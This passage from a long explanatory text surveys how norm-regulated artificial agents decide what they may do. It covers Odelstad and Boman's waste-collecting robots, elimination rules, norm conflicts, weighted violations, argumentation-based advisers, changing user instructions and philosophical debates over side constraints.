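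The literal readings of T5 and T7 are among the excluded combinations. Read literally, T5 would permit d to become true but forbid the other three changes. This is a good reason to reject the literal reading, but it doesn't show what "see to it" should mean instead.

In *Normative Positions within Norm-regulated Transition System Situations* (2014), Hjelmblom compared two answers. On one reading, an agent sees to it that d only if d is true because of the agent, and not if d would have been true anyway. The computer scientist Marek Sergot had distinguished four cases along these lines:

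- the agent brings it about that d
- the agent brings it about that not-d
- d holds, but the agent did not bring it about
- d does not hold, and the agent did not bring that about

These correspond to Hjelmblom's four changes, and permitting or forbidding each one gives 15 positions, excluding the combination that forbids all four. On this reading, however, T5 does forbid every action once d is true. Hjelmblom considers the reading reasonable for what he calls system norms, which express a designer's view of which states and changes are legal. But he finds that it does not seem to make T5 and T7 useful as norms for what an individual agent may do.

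The other reading builds on an observation in Odelstad's doctoral thesis. It describes behaviour by what happens to d in both possible starting states, which gives four kinds of behaviour instead of three.

| Behaviour | If d is true beforehand | If d is false beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| See to it that d | d stays true | d becomes true |
| See to it that not-d | d becomes false | d stays false |
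| Leave | d stays true | d stays false |
| Oppose | d becomes false | d becomes true |

An agent that opposes a condition always reverses it, like someone who flips the light switch on entering a room, whether the light is on or off. Such a person neither always ensures that the light is on nor always ensures that it is off, and so meets Kanger's definition of passivity, though nobody would call them passive. Odelstad observed that Kanger's formula did not account for this case.

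A behaviour is now permitted if the norm forbids neither of its two changes. If an agent shall see to it that d, the norm forbids d from becoming false and from staying false, which is the elimination rule for T5. A robot may leave an open door open, because this is part of seeing to it that the door is open. It is also part of leaving the door alone, but this overlap causes no problem because the two behaviours differ when the door starts closed. The rule for T7 follows in the same way.

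This reading explains the two rules that had seemed arbitrary, but does not preserve Lindahl's seven positions. Under T3, an agent may see to it that d or see to it that not-d, but may not be passive. Those two permitted behaviours include all four changes, so nothing is left to forbid, and T3 becomes indistinguishable from T1. Odelstad and Boman's rule for T3, which forbids an agent to leave d as it was, now amounts to a duty to oppose d. T2, T4 and T6 each split into two versions, depending on whether "passive" means leaving the condition alone or opposing it.

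Hjelmblom's work therefore gives a designer a sound basis for using the elimination rules, as long as "see to it that d" includes keeping d true. Hjelmblom says it is still an open problem which logical assumptions about seeing to it, leaving, opposing and obligation would correspond to this reading.

### Norms with compound consequences

Odelstad and Boman call a norm elementary if its consequence is a single position regarding a single condition. The condition may be complex, such as "the overlap is four, six or nine". A consequence is compound if it combines several positions.

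When a norm joins positions with "and", it forbids every action that any of the positions would forbid. Hjelmblom gives the example of two neighbouring estates, Whiteacre and Blackacre. Someone who owns only Whiteacre may paint its main building as she likes (T1), shall leave the colour of Blackacre's building alone (T6), and may not put a fence around both estates (T4). Alice owns Whiteacre and Bob owns Blackacre. Alice can paint her building white, paint it black, put up the fence or do nothing. T1 forbids none of these options, and neither does T6, because none of them would change the colour of Blackacre's building. T4 forbids the fence, so she may choose any of the other three.

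It is harder to tell which actions a norm forbids when the norm joins several positions with "or". Odelstad and Boman point out that such a norm at least forbids any action that all the alternatives would forbid, because the agent may not perform that action whichever position it is in.

The robot example needs the additional rule for "or". In plain words, the first norm is only that a robot "may not" bring about an overlap of two or three squares, and the formal translation for each number is "T4 or T6 or T7". But the official definition of a forbidden action uses only elementary norms. Of the eleven formal norms that correspond to the eight in plain words, only four are elementary, and none of those four forbids robot 1 to move east. With the rule for "or", the move is forbidden, because it changes the statement "the overlap is three" from false to true, and T4, T6 and T7 each forbid that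 change. A designer could also replace the compound consequence with T7 alone, which would eliminate the same moves in this case and make the norm elementary.

The rule for "or" can also permit too much. Suppose that, under a norm, a robot either must ensure that a door is open or must ensure that a light is on. The rule forbids only actions that leave the door closed and the light off. The robot could therefore close the door while the light is on, then open the door and switch off the light in a single action on its next turn. The rule forbids neither action, but if the same duty applied throughout, one of the two actions violated it.

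The result can also depend on how a designer writes the norm. T7 is logically equivalent to a pair of statements: the agent may not see to it that d, and it may not be passive with regard to d. The first translates into "T4 or T6 or T7" and the second into "T3 or T5 or T7". By the rule for "or", the first forbids only actions that make d true. The second forbids nothing, because no action is forbidden by all three of T3, T5 and T7. An agent given the pair could therefore leave d true, which T7 itself forbids.

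This means that Odelstad and Boman's two rules miss some prohibitions, which is consistent with their paper, since they claim only that the rules are sufficient to make an action forbidden. The reason is again the unclear status of passivity. The rule for T3 treats leaving things unchanged as passive, while the rules for T5 and T7 permit it when the condition is already as it should be.

Odelstad and Boman suggest it might be possible to prove that every prohibition following from a compound norm also follows from elementary norms, but they leave this as an open problem. A proof would let a designer ignore compound consequences when working out what an agent may do. Hjelmblom later reported that his estates program handles norms with compound grounds and consequences, but the consequences in its published norms combine positions only with "and".

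## What should an agent do when every action is forbidden?

The waste robots' norms can leave one of them without a permitted move. Suppose robot 1 stands at (5, 5), with robot 2 to its west at (4, 5) and robot 3 to its south at (5, 4). Robot 1's protected zone then overlaps each neighbour's by six squares. When the overlap is six, norm 6 requires a robot to keep it at four or more, and norm 7 always forbids an overlap of nine.

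| Robot 1's move | New square | Overlap with robot 2 | Overlap with robot 3 | Forbidden by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | (5, 6) | from 6 to 4 | from 6 to 3 | norm 6 |
| East | (6, 5) | from 6 to 3 | from 6 to 4 | norm 6 |
| West | (4, 5) | from 6 to 9 | from 6 to 4 | norm 7 |
| South | (5, 4) | from 6 to 4 | from 6 to 9 | norm 7 |

The permitted set is empty, so the choice set is empty too and the choice rule gives the robot no answer.

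The robots can reach this position without breaking a norm. If robot 2 steps south from (4, 6) when the others are already in place, its overlap rises from four to six with robot 1 and from two to four with robot 3, and no norm forbids either change.

Odelstad and Boman's definitions do not determine what happens next. Their tie-breaking function assigns an action to every set of actions, including the empty set. Taken literally, the function would make robot 1 perform some fixed action regardless of the norms. If a designer excludes the empty set, the formula for the next situation has no value, and the run stops for all three robots. Hjelmblom noticed that his more general framework can also produce an empty permitted set. He left the response to the designer of each application, because the right behaviour depends heavily on what the system is for.

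### Conflicts on paper and conflicts in practice

Norms 6 and 7 are consistent with each other. A robot could obey both by standing still, if it were able to, or by stepping sideways, if it had only one neighbour. The norms conflict here because of where the robots are and which moves they can make.

Other norms in the list do contradict each other, but this never causes trouble. When two zones overlap by one or two squares, norm 3 permits a robot to move so that they overlap by any number. Norm 4 forbids it to go from there to an overlap of six, and norm 7 forbids an overlap of nine. The norms therefore both permit and forbid these overlaps, but the robot cannot reach either in a single step: from an overlap of one it can reach only zero or two, and from an overlap of two only zero, one, three or four. A designer who checked only the wording of the norms would find this harmless contradiction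 but miss the case where every action is forbidden.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, adopt a definition of conflict that covers the case where every action is forbidden. Two requirements conflict when both are obligatory but cannot both be met. Whether both can be met depends on the situation, so the same two norms can conflict on one turn and not on the next.

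A conflict also creates a logical problem called normative explosion. Under Kanger's assumptions, if p and q are each obligatory, then so is "p and q", along with everything that follows from it. If p and q contradict each other, every statement follows, so the robot would have a duty to do everything, including things no norm mentions. Kanger's logic does not allow contradictory obligations, but a designer who writes norms by hand may produce them anyway.

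Kasenberg and Scheutz conclude that an agent needs one mechanism to stop a contradiction from spreading and another to decide what to do about it. The elimination procedure provides the first because it only rules out actions, so a contradiction can at most rule out all of them. It provides no way to decide what to do when that happens.

### Doing nothing

The simplest remedy is to add an action that no norm forbids. Robot 1 could then "pass", because standing still leaves both overlaps at six, and under the elimination rules norm 6 forbids only actions that leave an overlap below four. As soon as robot 2 or robot 3 makes a permitted move, robot 1 has a permitted move again. But if both neighbours also prefer to stay where they are, all three could stand still indefinitely.

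Doing nothing works as a neutral action here because none of the robots' norms requires anything to change. If a norm did require a change, doing nothing would break it. A designer who wants a guaranteed neutral action must therefore give up strict duties to act, or at least check that each duty can be met in every situation where it applies.

Doing nothing would defeat the purpose of many machines. Kasenberg and Scheutz simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot with a duty to keep all rooms clean at all times. The robot shares two rooms with a human who keeps making messes, and it has to stop cleaning to recharge its battery. Even if this duty is its only norm, the robot cannot fully obey it, because some room will eventually be dirty whatever the robot does, including waiting.

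### Breaking the least important norm

If every action breaks a norm, a designer can rank the norms and let the agent break the one that matters least. Suppose norm 7 ranks above norm 6 in the robots' system. Robot 1 may then ignore norm 6 and move north or east, choosing whichever square has more waste. The ranking has no effect when some action is permitted, because the agent always prefers an action that breaks no norm.

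A ranking also helps when people's duties clash. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) gives the example of an employee, Andy, who must not disclose confidential information to other companies but must share information about a joint project with one of them. The goal is to find a conflict-free set of norms that includes the most important and relevant ones. Somebody has to supply the policy that ranks Andy's duties.

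An agent needs a further criterion to choose between norms of equal rank. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest giving each norm a numerical weight and obeying the compatible set of norms with the greatest total weight. Their simulation uses only weights: 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting a human who is talking, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot, and 40,000 for protecting humans from injury.

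At each step, the robot decides whether to keep or suspend each norm, and suspending a norm adds a penalty equal to its weight. Each step of delay reduces a penalty by 1%, so a penalty of 1 counts as 0.99 after one step and 0.9801 after two. The robot plans to minimise the expected total penalty.

| Situation | Option | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot and dries in three steps | wait | 2.97 |
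| | vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass, and the robot cannot warn the human | ignore it for one step | at least 5,001 |
| | vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass, and the robot can interrupt the human's phone call | warn the human, then leave the glass | 103.96 |
| | vacuum it | 200 |

The robot waits for the puddle to dry, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. If the human makes a mess in the other room while it waits, it cleans that up. If the robot cannot warn the human about the glass, it vacuums the glass despite the damage to itself, because the human has a one in eight chance of walking into the room at each step. Even a single step of delay therefore has an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. If the robot can give a warning, it interrupts the call to do so and never cleans up the glass.

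These choices seem sensible, but they depend on numbers that the designer has to pick. In the phone-call case, almost all of the 103.96 comes from leaving the floor dirty forever, which adds 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 and so on, for a sum of 100. If violations counted for only 0.5% less with each step instead of 1%, this sum would be 200 and the total would be 203.98, so the robot would vacuum the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that whether future violations should count for less at all is debatable.

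A common scale also allows enough small violations to outweigh a grave one. By these weights, a one-off 1 in 500 risk of injuring someone carries a penalty of 80, less than the penalty for a permanently dirty floor. The system in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) prevents this by giving each rule both a weight and a priority level. Rules on the same level can be traded off by weight, but no amount of compliance with lower rules justifies breaking a higher one. If the rule against injury had its own higher level, the robot would have to leave the floor dirty, even to avoid a one in a million risk of injury. Strict levels therefore work badly when every action carries some risk.

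The method also requires much more computation as norms accumulate. Each norm can be kept or suspended, so four norms give 16 combinations at every step, and twenty give more than a million. The robot must also be given the probability of each outcome of each action in advance.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) considers an agent that does not know which norms apply. In its example, an emergency vehicle approaches an autonomous car from behind, so the car has a duty to move right, with a weight of 1. If a cyclist is on its right, a prohibition on moving right also applies, with a weight of 2. Staying where it is breaks the duty to yield, so when the cyclist is there, the car breaks a norm whether it moves right or stays.

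If the car knows that the cyclist is there, it should stay and accept a penalty of 1 rather than 2. If it knows that the road is clear, it should move right, which carries no penalty. If it cannot tell, Engesser and Ciabattoni have it compare the worst cases. The penalty could be 2 for moving right and is 1 for staying, so the car stays, even when the road is clear. They use the worst case because they consider the best case unrealistic and see no reason to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, as an average would. But under this rule, a slight chance of a cyclist counts as much as a strong one.

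They then reword the norms so that they depend on the car's beliefs. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it cannot rule out a cyclist. Only one of these norms can apply at a time, so the conflict disappears, and a car that is unsure about the cyclist can stay where it is without breaking either norm. The emergency vehicle is delayed just as long as before, but the car now has a rule it can follow using only what it knows. When all the norms have this form and the car's beliefs are true, the choice that is best according to its beliefs is also best given the facts, and standard optimisation software can find it.

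A program can also use a least-violation rule only as a fallback. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a selection procedure that limits expected violations. The agent first discards all actions that exceed the limit. If that would leave no actions, it keeps the ones with the best score instead.

Outside observers can use the same kind of ranking. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes a monitor that must infer what an agent did without having seen it. If every action the agent could have taken was forbidden, a monitor that presumes innocence assumes the agent broke the least important norm.

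All of these rules require somebody to define when a violation is unavoidable. *PAVE* (2026) simulates societies of language-model agents in which an agent considering a violation has to judge whether the violation is the minimum action needed and whether a compliant action would have the same outcome. An agent may therefore cross at a red light to escape a fire. This test is looser than requiring that no permitted action exist, because the agent could comply with the traffic rule by standing still in the fire.

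### Norms for what to do after a breach

A secondary norm, which philosophers call a contrary-to-duty obligation, applies only once an agent has broken another norm. A hospital that bans robots from an isolation ward could also require any robot that has entered to go straight to a disinfection point. The second norm limits the damage after a robot enters but does not help it decide whether to enter.

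Weights alone can express such norms. Suppose that entering the ward has a weight of 3 and failing to disinfect afterwards has a weight of 1. Staying out then has a total weight of 0, entering and then disinfecting has a total of 3, and entering without disinfecting has a total of 4. As Engesser and Ciabattoni point out, breaking both norms is worse than breaking only the primary one for any positive weights. The values start to matter when a third norm interferes, such as a duty to deliver an urgent medicine before doing anything else.

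In a DALMAS, a secondary norm of this kind would have no effect, because it applies only after a breach and agents cannot break norms. If a designer lets trapped robots break norms, the state has to record past breaches so that the secondary norms can apply. The designer also has to foresee which breaches will occur and check that the remedy is possible when they do. Otherwise, a robot that breaks norm 6 to escape from its neighbours could reach a position where the secondary norm again forbids every action.

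### Settling exceptions by argument

If a robot enters an isolation ward to deliver an urgent medicine, we can say that it broke a rule for a good reason, or that the rule has an exception for emergencies and the robot did not break it. The least-violation approach gives the first description, while Alcaraz uses the second. An exception "defeats" the norm, and an agent that does not follow a defeated norm commits no violation. The difference matters if violations lead to sanctions or secondary duties. Using exceptions also requires someone to decide which ones hold.

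An adviser called *Jiminy*, after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience, leaves this decision to a debate between stakeholders. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) introduced the design, and Alcaraz describes how it works. In one example, the stakeholders in a smart home are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. They cannot answer questions every time the system has to act, so Jiminy represents each stakeholder by an "avatar", a set of rules that models their norms and reasoning. The avatars receive a description of the situation and construct arguments from it. Jiminy then works out which arguments conflict and which survive.

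The method for finding the surviving arguments comes from Dung's theory of abstract argumentation, which ignores their content and considers only which arguments attack which. Suppose the avatars in a hospital produce four arguments:

- A: The ward is under isolation, so the robot may not enter.
- B: A patient needs the medicine immediately, so the isolation rule does not apply. (This attacks A.)
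- C: A nurse can collect the medicine at the door. (This attacks B.)
- D: No nurse is on duty. (This attacks C.)

Nothing attacks D, so it survives and defeats C. With C defeated, B survives and defeats A, and the robot may enter. If a nurse is on duty, D no longer applies. C then defeats B, A survives, and the robot has to stay outside. The method can therefore handle exceptions to exceptions, to any depth, and the chain of arguments also serves as an explanation of the decision.

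Argumentation does not always produce a verdict. If two arguments attack each other and no other argument defeats either of them, then neither is accepted in the most cautious version of the theory. When the arguments do not resolve a dilemma, Jiminy takes up to two further steps. It first combines the norms of all the stakeholders, in case their joint expertise settles the matter. If this fails too, it uses context-dependent rules to decide whose view takes precedence, which means ranking the stakeholders rather than the norms.

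A vote would be simpler, but Alcaraz objects that it would prevent a stakeholder with a highly relevant argument from changing the others' minds. He also lists several weaknesses in Jiminy. Constructing and comparing the arguments takes a lot of computation. The avatars may reveal sensitive information, such as the inner workings of a manufacturer's product. Jiminy requires everything the stakeholders know to be made explicit, which could discourage them from taking part. It cannot handle uncertainty. It also approves actions before the agent performs them and does not adapt to what follows, which can make the agent short-sighted.

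### When people change the norms

The waste robots' norms stay fixed throughout a run, whereas people often revise their instructions, and a new instruction may contradict an old one. Someone who said weeks ago that she did not want help with the cooking may now ask for help with the vegetables. This example comes from *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024), which presents a method for resolving a continuous stream of such norms. ("Defeasible" means that later information can overturn a conclusion.)

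*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) extends this work to an agent that checks its plans against a person's current wishes. Its rules depend on which instruction is broader and, in some cases, which came later. Most of the examples concern a woman and her medical records.

| Karli's instructions | Result |
|---|---|
| A ban on sharing her records, and later permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions | The agent may tell her husband. |
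| A duty to tell her children about her health conditions, and later a ban on sharing her records | The agent may not tell her children. |
| Permission to share her records, and a ban on telling her husband about her prescriptions, in either order | The agent may share the records, but may not tell her husband about the prescriptions. |
| Permission to share her records, and a ban on upsetting her husband, in either order | The agent may share the records unless this would upset her husband. |

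A later permission therefore overrides an earlier prohibition that fully covers it. When the prohibition is narrower than the permission, or the two only partly overlap, the prohibition takes precedence whichever came first. In Odelstad and Boman's procedure, by contrast, a permission has no effect on the permitted set. Under the newer rules, a supervisor who noticed that robot 1 was trapped could free it by permitting it to move away from robot 3.

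The agent also needs an assumption about acts that no instruction mentions. What Olson and colleagues call permissive closure allows these acts, as it does for the waste robots, while prohibitive closure forbids them. Olson and colleagues consider permissive closure more reasonable for simple acts such as walking, and prohibitive closure more reasonable for sensitive ones such as sharing personal information.

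Under prohibitive closure, the agent starts with no permission to share anything, but it does not get stuck because it can always decline. The method treats an obligation as only a permission, so Karli's demand that her children be told does not cause the agent to tell them. It only permits the agent to do so if a plan to tell them comes up. Refusing to act therefore never counts as a violation, so the agent always has a neutral action available, which the vacuum-cleaning robot did not. The drawback is that nobody can use the system to make the agent do something.

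Olson and colleagues tested the method in SocialBot, a dialogue agent that learns what users like and whom it may tell. In one test, a user called Plato likes juice and soda. He first forbids the agent to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then permits it to share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer. The permission came later, but it covers only juice, and the prohibition covers only Socrates. Neither includes the other, so the prohibition takes precedence.

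SocialBot gave the expected answer in all 1,536 dialogues. Olson and colleagues generated the dialogues to cover every combination of conflicts and wrote the expected answers themselves, so the result shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules match what people mean. Plato, for example, might well have intended his second statement as an exception to the first. The test also involved only one kind of action, sharing preferences. The method considers one person's norms at a time, so if Plato permitted the agent to reveal something that another user had forbidden it to reveal, the agent would have no way to weigh their instructions against each other.

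## Could the norms be built into the preferences instead?

A DALMAS first applies its norms as a filter, then applies the agent's preferences. A designer could try to merge the two steps into one ranking, so that the agent avoids forbidden actions because it ranks them low. If this always worked, the filter would be only a convenient notation.

### One ranking instead of two steps

Robot 1's moves were worth 10 (east), 4 (north), 4 (south) and 1 (west), and a norm forbade it to go east. Suppose the designer moves east to the bottom of the ranking. North and south now tie for first, so the robot chooses between them, as it did with the filter. Moving forbidden actions to the bottom works whenever at least one action is permitted, because a permitted action then always ranks first and the permitted actions keep their original order.

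This is the simplest form of lexicographic choice, which compares options by norm violations first and uses preferences only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, where a word's second letter affects its place only among words with the same first letter.

The two methods differ when every action is forbidden. The filter then selects nothing, while the merged ranking selects the forbidden action the agent most prefers. A designer would need more than these two levels to make the trapped robot break norm 6 rather than norm 7.

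The merged ranking also applies to only one situation. Suppose robot 2 is at (5, 5) and robot 1 is at either (2, 5) or (3, 6), neither of which holds any waste. From either position, robot 1 can reach (3, 5), which holds 10 units of waste, and (2, 6), which holds 4. Its other moves offer no more than 4 units.

- From (2, 5), the robots' zones do not overlap. Norm 1 forbids the move to (3, 5), so the robot prefers (2, 6).
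- From (3, 6), the zones already overlap by two squares. Norm 1 does not apply and no other norm forbids an overlap of three, so the robot moves to (3, 5).

If everything else is equal, the robot can reach the same two states in both cases, but it chooses differently between them. No fixed ranking of states can produce both choices, so a designer has to rank the moves separately in each situation or include the robot's previous position in the state.

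### How large must a penalty be?

A designer could also subtract a penalty from the utility of every forbidden action. If the penalty for moving east is p, the move is worth 10 − p. Any penalty greater than 6 brings this below 4, so the robot makes the same choice as it would with the filter. A penalty of exactly 6 produces a three-way tie, and with a smaller penalty the robot goes east.

In general, the penalty has to exceed the largest amount by which a forbidden action could beat the best permitted one. If no square can hold more than 50 units, a penalty of 51 is always enough. If there is no limit, no finite penalty is always enough. For any penalty p, a forbidden square could hold p + 5 units, which would still be worth 5 after the penalty, and the robot would prefer it to north.

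The designer can avoid this problem by rescaling the utilities. If u units of waste count as u/(1 + u), then 10 becomes 0.91, 4 becomes 0.8 and 1 becomes 0.5. The rescaled value is always below 1, so a penalty of 1 is always enough, and the permitted moves stay in the same order. However, rescaling changes how the robot treats risk. It would prefer a guaranteed 4 units (0.8) to an even chance of 10 units or nothing (0.45), although the gamble yields 5 units on average.

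An infinite penalty also works unless every action is forbidden. In that case, every action is worth minus infinity, so the robot has no reason to prefer one to another.

| Method | If something is permitted | If nothing is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | best permitted action | no action |
| Forbidden actions ranked last | best permitted action | best forbidden action |
| Finite penalty larger than any possible gain | best permitted action | forbidden action with the highest utility after its penalty |
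| Infinite penalty | best permitted action | all actions tie |

### What if an action only might break a norm?

Suppose moving east is normally harmless but breaks the norm with probability 0.01, perhaps because the robot's wheels sometimes slip. The expected penalty is 0.01p. The robot stays away only if 10 − 0.01p is less than 4, so p must exceed 600. If the probability were one in a million, p would have to exceed 6 million.

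A penalty of 7, which was enough when the violation was certain, would let the robot accept any risk below 6/7, or about 86%. The size of the penalty hardly matters when a violation is certain, as long as it is large enough, but when a violation is only possible, it determines how much risk the robot will accept for a given gain.

With a filter, the designer has to set the limit on risk directly. A filter that forbids every action that could break a norm would leave most real robots with nothing to do, while one that forbids only actions certain to break a norm would let the robot take a 99% risk of a violation for a single unit of waste.

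A threshold is more practical. A designer might forbid any move with more than a 0.5% chance of a violation, but small risks add up. If a robot makes 200 moves that each carry an independent 0.4% risk, the threshold permits every move, yet the chance of at least one violation is about 55%. The result also depends on what counts as one action, since a long journey could exceed the threshold even if each of its steps stays below it.

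Lexicographic choice could instead minimise the probability of a violation first, but it would then have the same fault as strict priority levels between norms. The robot would give up any amount of waste to reduce the risk of a violation from 0.0011 to 0.0010.

An infinite penalty has the opposite fault, because it makes every risk of incurring it equally bad. A 1% chance of an infinite loss and a 99% chance both have an expected value of minus infinity.

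A threshold combined with a finite penalty avoids both extremes. If the threshold were 5% and the penalty 1,000, the filter would permit the 1% risk of going east, but the move would be worth 10 − 10 = 0, so the robot would go north. The designer must then justify both numbers, and even a designer who wants strict norms has to say how much risk is acceptable.

### Norms that depend on what else is available

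An agent's choices are contraction consistent if any option it chooses from a large set is also one it chooses from every smaller set that contains it. In symbols, where C(S) is the choice set for the options in S:

if x ∈ S ⊆ T and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S)

Every agent that picks the best option by a fixed ranking has this property. It lets a program go through a long list in batches without discarding the overall winner.

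The DALMAS filter is contraction consistent within a situation. If robot 1 could not go south but everything else stayed the same, north would still be the best permitted move. Whether the elimination rules forbid a move depends on the states before and after it, so removing one move never makes another forbidden.

Some ordinary norms do not work like this. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen imagined a dinner guest who will not take the last apple. She takes an apple when the basket holds two, but nothing when it holds only one. Removing the apple she would have left therefore changes her choice. This breaks contraction consistency, even though her choices are reasonable.

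Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, studied a related rule of politeness. A person takes the second-largest item if one item is larger than all the others, and otherwise takes one of the largest. Applied to robot 1, this rule would exclude east and leave north and south, just as norm 1 does. But if only north and west were available, north would be the uniquely largest option and the robot would have to go west, even though it could choose north from the full set.

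Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, object that such a rule suits only a narrow class of cases. If a basket holds an apple and an orange, a guest who prefers apples would have to take the orange, even if everyone else at the table preferred oranges. The rule uses only the guest's own ranking, but politeness depends on what the others want.

Bossert and Suzumura's own model is more general. It represents a norm as a list of pairs (S, w), each meaning that the agent may not choose option w when the set of available options, or menu, is S. The norm against taking the last apple has one pair, ({nothing, apple}, apple). The agent removes the forbidden options and chooses the best of the rest, using the same ranking for every menu. They assume that at least one option always remains.

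This is the same rule as in a simple DALMAS, except that a norm can now refer to the menu. It also changes what an observer can learn from a choice. Economists usually infer that a person who picks x when y is available likes x at least as much as y. Bossert and Suzumura allow this inference only if the norms permitted y. If a norm forbids taking the last apple, a guest who leaves it may still prefer the apple to nothing.

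They then prove when an agent's choices fit a given set of norms together with some preference ordering. If the agent's choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that a permitted option is at least as good as every other permitted option on the menu, the agent must include that option in its choice set. An agent fails this test if it takes an apple over an orange at one meal and the orange over the apple at another, provided both were permitted both times and it was not indifferent.

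The test means something only if the observer knows the norms in advance. Otherwise any behaviour would pass, because the observer could claim a norm had forbidden every option the agent did not take. Bossert and Suzumura accept any list of norms as input, but say they are not recommending every such list.

The guest can still count as maximising a single ranking if the options are described in more detail. Her first choice is to take an apple when another is left over, her second is to take nothing, and her third is to take the last apple. One of the paper's referees suggested a formulation of this kind, which ranks pairs of an option and a menu. But if every option is treated as different on every menu, no two choices can conflict, so contraction consistency no longer rules anything out.

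A DALMAS can include a last-apple norm without this device. For example, a hospital might forbid a robot to occupy the last free charging dock, with "only one dock is free" as the ground of the norm. The state records how many docks are free, so having one free dock is a different situation from having two. Contraction consistency within each situation therefore guarantees less than it may seem to.

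A menu can also change an agent's choice without any norm, by giving the agent information. In another of Sen's examples, somebody accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine shows what kind of household it is. A DALMAS agent already knows the full state, so it learns nothing from its menu.

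Sen also considered agents that must choose before they have finished comparing their options. Suppose a robot cannot decide whether collecting waste is better or worse than saving its battery. Neither action is then at least as good as the other, so the DALMAS formula would give an empty choice set even though both are permitted. Sen's chooser can take any permissible option if she prefers no other to it, so she could take either. Odelstad and Boman avoid the problem by requiring a complete ranking.

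### One violation to prevent five

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two ways to take rights seriously. The first treats avoiding violations as a goal, so a person should do whatever leads to the fewest violations. The second treats rights as "side constraints", which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. In his example, a mob is about to rampage through part of a town, and punishing a man known to be innocent would pacify it. The authorities should punish him if the goal is to minimise violations, but they may not if rights are side constraints.

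The DALMAS filter treats norms as side constraints on the agent whose turn it is. Suppose a norm forbids robots to enter an isolation ward, and a hospital robot could stop five others from entering by going in itself and closing an inner door. The filter would still forbid it to enter. This case can arise when the robot shares the building with people or with another supplier's machines, but not when every agent there is a DALMAS agent, because none of the others would break the norm.

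It seems odd to forbid a violation that would prevent five others of the same kind. If entering the ward is bad enough to prohibit, five entries are presumably worse than one. Samuel Scheffler raised this objection in the 1980s, asking how such a restriction could be rational.

Nozick replied that side constraints express the idea that people are ends in themselves, each with a separate life, whom others may not use merely as means. The constraints do not come from calculating how bad violations are. Sacrificing the innocent man does not compensate him, however many people it protects. Nozick left open whether a constraint could give way to prevent a catastrophe. His reply explains a ban on harming people, but it gives little support to a rule about how closely two waste robots may approach each other.

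A designer who cares only about the total number of violations has a more practical reason to build a strict filter. A robot that may break a norm whenever it expects this to prevent several other violations will sometimes be wrong, and anyone can manipulate it by threatening to commit five violations unless it commits one. A strict filter might therefore lead to fewer violations overall. But this does not show that breaking the norm would be wrong in the rare case where the robot's prediction is certain.

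Another response is to put the constraint back into the ranking. Philosophers call this consequentialising. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the method looks for a ranking of outcomes such that choosing the best outcome gives the same, or nearly the same, verdicts as the original theory in every possible world. For a side constraint, the ranking usually has to differ from one agent to another. Compare two outcomes:

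- A: Robot 1 enters the ward, and nobody else does.
- B: Robots 2 to 6 enter the ward, and robot 1 does not.

Robot 1 must rank B above A because it is forbidden to enter, even to keep the others out. Robot 7, which can prevent either outcome without entering, should rank A above B because A has fewer violations. A single ranking shared by both robots would be wrong for one of them.

The ranking may also have to change over time. Suppose robot 1 could avoid five entries of its own tomorrow by entering once today. If it ranked outcomes only by the number of its own violations, it would enter today. To reproduce the constraint, it must rank one violation now as worse than five of its own later. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* therefore describes the method as allowing value to be relative to both agents and times. The paper turns an absolute ban on lying into, roughly, a rule that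 each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies, which brings back the difficulty with infinite penalties under risk.

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argued that the method cannot succeed for every moral theory. If it could, consequentialism, the view that we should always maximise the good, would be empty, because every theory would be compatible with it. He broke the view down into conditions and showed that some theories fail to meet them. One condition is that the good is the same for every agent, which rules out giving robots 1 and 7 different rankings. Another is that there are no moral dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. The DALMAS filter fails this condition because it can forbid every action, whereas a ranking of finitely many actions always puts at least one at the top.

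Defenders of agent-relative rankings can drop the requirement that the good be the same for everyone. Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, points out that this gives up the impartiality that attracts many people to consequentialism. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* proposes a way to keep a common standard by having agents assess states from a first-person perspective. Every robot could then follow the same principle, that "I enter the ward" is worse than "five others enter it". Such a principle is easy to program, whether or not it counts as neutral between agents, because the functions in a DALMAS already take the agent as an input. Identical robots can therefore share one formula and still rank A and B differently.

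Even a ranking that gives all the right verdicts may not explain them. Thomas Nagel explained side constraints by the disvalue that certain actions have for the agent who performs them. *Consequentialism, Agent-Relativity, and Moral Side-Constraints* rejects this account, arguing that a theory of what is valuable for a person does not directly explain why she must not use certain means to her ends.

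A designer may need only the same behaviour from both approaches, but a separate filter is easier to change. When a hospital lifts a rule, its engineers can delete one norm and leave the preferences alone. If they had built the norm into the preferences, they would have to work out how the robot would have ranked the ward route without it.

### Agents that weigh violations against goals

Some agent designs deliberately let a goal outweigh a norm. In Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, the agent generates whole plans, including plans that break norms, and chooses one with the highest utility:

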